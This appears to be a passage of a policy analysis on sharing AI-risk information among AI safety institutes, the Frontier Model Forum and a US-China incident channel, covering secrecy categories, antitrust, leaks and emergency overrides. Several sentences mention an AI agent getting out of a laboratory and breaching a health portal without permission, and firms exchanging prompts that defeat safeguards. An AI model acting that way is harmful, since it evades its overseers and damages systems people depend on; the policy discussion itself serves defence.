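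Thurnherr's proposal for the international network of AI institutes would produce a similar division. It would sort information into three categories, based on whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or threaten national security and whether the material is proprietary or otherwise sensitive.

| Category | Examples | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| "No Brainers" | Evaluation standards, definitions of an AI incident, testing software | Share by default |
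| "Gray Area" | Risk estimates, detailed test methods, test results once a model is on the market | Decide case by case |
| "High Trust" | Test results before release, access to unreleased models, model weights, firms' reports of cyber incidents | Keep out of the network for now, perhaps share with particular allies |

An assessment of an unreleased model would contain risk estimates and early test results, so under these rules the institutes would seldom share it, though they would readily share the tools for writing one. The categories are recommendations and don't show what the institutes have actually exchanged. At the network's first meeting, its members promised to share research, domestic test results and technical tools "as appropriate", which left each member free to share very little.

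Thurnherr expects the categories to need frequent revision. Today the institutes rely on companies' goodwill for access to models, so they have a strong reason to protect what companies tell them. If governments gained more power to demand the information, goodwill would matter less and the institutes could share more.

### The AI firms' agreement

The Frontier Model Forum has got competitors to exchange information they would normally guard. Its six members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed an agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers to define the agreement's scope, even though sharing is voluntary and all six firms are from one country.

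The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement covers weaknesses in models, attempts to steal or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published by the Forum, lists nine permitted uses for what a member receives, such as improving safeguards or testing its own models, all of which must serve safety or security. The scope is deliberately narrow so that people working on a particular risk can contact each other without receiving many irrelevant reports.

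The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that by February 2026 member firms had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of prompts that defeat safeguards, and better safety procedures. The Forum also used this material to write guidance and build test data for biology and cybersecurity requests that could have harmless or harmful purposes. It says the exchange made members' models safer, but it is describing its own programme. It gives no count of reports and no specific case, so outsiders cannot tell whether a firm has ever reported something that embarrassed it.

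A marketing page, *Frontier Model Forum*, relays an April 2026 Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange ways of detecting "adversarial distillation", in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of theirs without permission. If the report is right, the three firms cooperated where each was protecting its own product. That is weaker evidence that they would share a finding that might delay a launch.

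The Forum planned to extend the agreement to other AI companies and to explore sharing with governments. Until it does, firms such as xAI and the Chinese developers are outside the agreement. Governments hear what individual companies decide to tell them.

### The US–China incident channel

After a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese State Council calls it "AI". The two countries also promised another round of talks in or by November.

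US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Much of that would be easy to share under Thurnherr's categories. Ten days later, after meeting Xi Jinping again, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of the guardrails or of when negotiations would start. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave 27 November as the date of the next AI talks.

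There is no public sign that the channel has carried a warning. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of mid-November, the two governments had still not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. An article by a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, published as 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, had listed the questions negotiators had to settle: which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what to do if a country failed to report one.

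The threshold for an alert will determine how much the channel is used. In comments to VOA, the China specialist Paul Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent entering websites in either country without permission, while Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An incident like the breach of the Australian health portal would call for an alert under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's, since the agent is not known to have done comparable harm.

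Triolo also said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The United States was still designing one in November. Without it, Washington could warn Beijing only about incidents that American firms chose to report or that officials happened to discover.

A channel between two states can also close when they quarrel. China suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In November 2023 the two countries agreed to reopen it, but they used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A combined body with many members might keep passing messages during such a dispute, but it could not make either side send them.

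Thurnherr would keep detailed reports of companies' cyber incidents out of a network of largely friendly institutes, while two rivals have agreed to use the channel to warn each other about AI incidents. The two approaches are compatible because a warning can contain less detail than those reports. An alert to a hospital's government can report that an agent has got in and list the accounts to shut down, without describing how the agent got out of the laboratory.

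### Rules for competitors and unequal members

Competition law is meant to stop rivals from coordinating, and it makes no general exception for good motives. If a combined body told six AI firms that a new capability was dangerous and all six postponed their launches, a regulator might ask whether they had agreed to do so. Communicating through an institution would not remove the suspicion, since courts can treat rivals who coordinate through a common contact as having made an agreement.

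The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that firms needed clear guidance on what they could share under antitrust and export control law. A combined body would need the same guidance from every country where its members do business. Governments could protect the exchange of specified safety information, but not of information about prices, customers or launch dates.

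A rule that members may use shared information only for safety is hard to enforce because, as Thurnherr notes, research that makes AI safer also makes it more reliable. An engineer who learned how a rival firm had stopped its model from making dangerous mistakes might use that knowledge to improve her own product without deceiving anyone.

Reciprocity is also a problem because members have such unequal amounts to offer. The Forum stresses that sharing depends on trust and usually runs in both directions, and firms are unlikely to keep contributing if competitors only take. But most of the 40 states in the example have no frontier AI firm and no nuclear weapons. If they could receive only as much as they gave, a government with weak hospitals and an exposed power grid would get few warnings. It would make more sense to require reciprocity for detailed evidence and send urgent warnings to everyone.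 Smaller states could contribute reports of attacks on their own networks, which a laboratory cannot produce. A strict quota would be a mistake because members could meet it with useless reports.

The body also has to decide how to respond to leaks. It could dismiss an employee who leaked and waive her immunity so that a national court could try her, as the OPCW can. If a member government leaked, the body could do little more than stop sending it reports. The body would then lose that government's own contributions, so it might hesitate to cut off one of the two states that supplied nuclear data.

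A contract could impose fines on firms, but the fines would have to be very large. If using a competitor's secret saves a company $300 million and the chance of detection is one in five, the fine must exceed $300 million ÷ 0.2 = $1.5 billion for cheating to lose money on average. Raising the chance of detection would be more practical. The body could record who opened each file, and could vary the wording slightly between copies so that a leaked passage could be traced to its recipient. Members who compared copies would notice the differences but might not know which ones mattered.

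### Warnings that cannot wait for consent

An originator's veto is most dangerous when a warning is urgent. The originator bears the losses from disclosure but often little of the harm that a warning would prevent. Suppose a threat has a 10 percent chance of being real, and a warning would prevent 100 units of damage if it is. The warning is worth 10 units on average, so the body should send it even if it would also help attackers do 3 units of damage. But a firm that expects the news to cost it 15 units in lost sales and lawsuits would veto it.

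The World Health Organization's outbreak rules suggest a remedy, which is to agree in advance on the conditions that end confidentiality. A combined body could let an owner's veto lapse when three conditions hold:

1. Serious harm could occur before the normal clearance process finishes.
2. The people receiving the warning can do something useful with it.
3. A less revealing version would not let them do it.

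The owner could have 24 hours to propose its own wording. If it did not, the body would send only the minimum, such as which systems to disconnect or which symptoms to look for, and withhold the source and the technical explanation. The Forum cautions that reporting deadlines can produce unreliable reports if they assume someone has already found the cause. A first alert should therefore contain only what is known, and a fuller account can follow.

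The body would need a few people on call to decide, because 46 members could not meet in time. Suppose it appoints three judges, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing a justified warning. If all three must agree, they would block 27 percent of justified warnings. If two are enough, the figure falls to about 3 percent:

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8 percent

A majority rule protects owners in the same way. If each judge has a 10 percent chance of approving an unjustified release, at least two of the three would approve it about 3 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent if any one of them could act alone. The benefit would be smaller in practice, because all three would read the same evidence and could make the same mistake.

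An override works only where the body holds the information. In an archive or a set of compartments, the body could draft the warning itself. A hub could pass on only the conclusions it had already received, and a state in a bilateral exchange would have to break its promise to the sender. Nuclear data is harder, because international judges could not set aside American law. For that data, a combined body could probably obtain at most a promise that the owner will write a releasable warning by a deadline.

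Any override of owners' control over their information could discourage contributions. A government that fears losing control of its intelligence may withhold it, leaving other members without the warning or the evidence. Limiting the override to protective advice and showing owners the conditions before they deposit anything would reduce that fear. Owners would judge the rule largely by its first few uses.

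### Appeals against unnecessary secrecy

Most disputes over secrecy would be less urgent. For example, a member might think a state had hidden a paragraph to avoid embarrassment, or that a firm had labelled ordinary test results as trade secrets. A combined body's reviewers could not order a government to release its secrets, because no authority stands above the member states.

Reviewers could read a restricted passage and tell members what they thought of the restriction, much as METR did with OpenAI's redactions. If they found no good reason for a secrecy label, they could say so publicly without disclosing the contents. That would embarrass the passage's owner and help members decide how far to trust the report. For a nuclear passage, though, the reviewers would have to come from states that could already read it, and those may include the state under suspicion.

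Expiry dates on secrecy would make some appeals unnecessary. A company's test results might lose protection a year after the model went on sale, unless the company gave a new reason for keeping them secret. Details that would help an attacker would need a separate review, since they are dangerous whether or not the model is on sale. Owners of the information should also be able to appeal against its release. Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, asked for clarity about when information that firms volunteer to an agency might become public. A company that could not predict when its information might be released would have good reason to tell the body as little as possible.

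### The case for leaving the three regimes separate

Meserole argued that improving existing channels, where people already trust each other, would be faster and more effective than setting up new institutions. He was speaking about cybersecurity and AI, and the Forum depends on the industry that a new institution might burden, but his argument applies just as well to a combined body. Six firms took a year to define the Forum's agreement. A treaty covering 40 states and three kinds of secret would take far longer, and AI models would change several times in the meantime.

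Joining the regimes could also make each less effective. Biologists might find nuclear secrecy labels on work they could previously discuss with anyone. A spying scandal on the nuclear side could drive out uninvolved AI firms, much as the spying allegations about UNSCOM damaged trust in inspectors generally. If the institutions were separate, the others would keep working when one failed. If only one threat in 20 involved more than one field, a joint process would not improve the assessment of the other 19 and might delay it.

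But separate channels have not always informed the people who needed the information. Meserole himself told the subcommittee that the latest models' cyber abilities had caught policymakers and the public off guard, even though they followed a long-standing trend. AI firms already had voluntary links to the government. He took the surprise as a reason to strengthen those links, but it also shows that a channel can exist for years without its contents reaching decision-makers.

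Better links within each field would not show how the fields interact. In the two-step attack, an AI institute and a biological agency could each measure its own part correctly and still underestimate the danger. Someone has to combine their figures, but this does not require a common archive. Three separate regimes could appoint a joint team for particular cases and otherwise keep their own rules.

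The choice depends heavily on how often serious threats cross from one field to another, and there seems to be no published count. Governments could make a rough estimate by asking cleared reviewers how many conclusions in each field's old assessments would have changed with evidence from the other fields. If the number were close to zero, a permanent combined body would be hard to justify.
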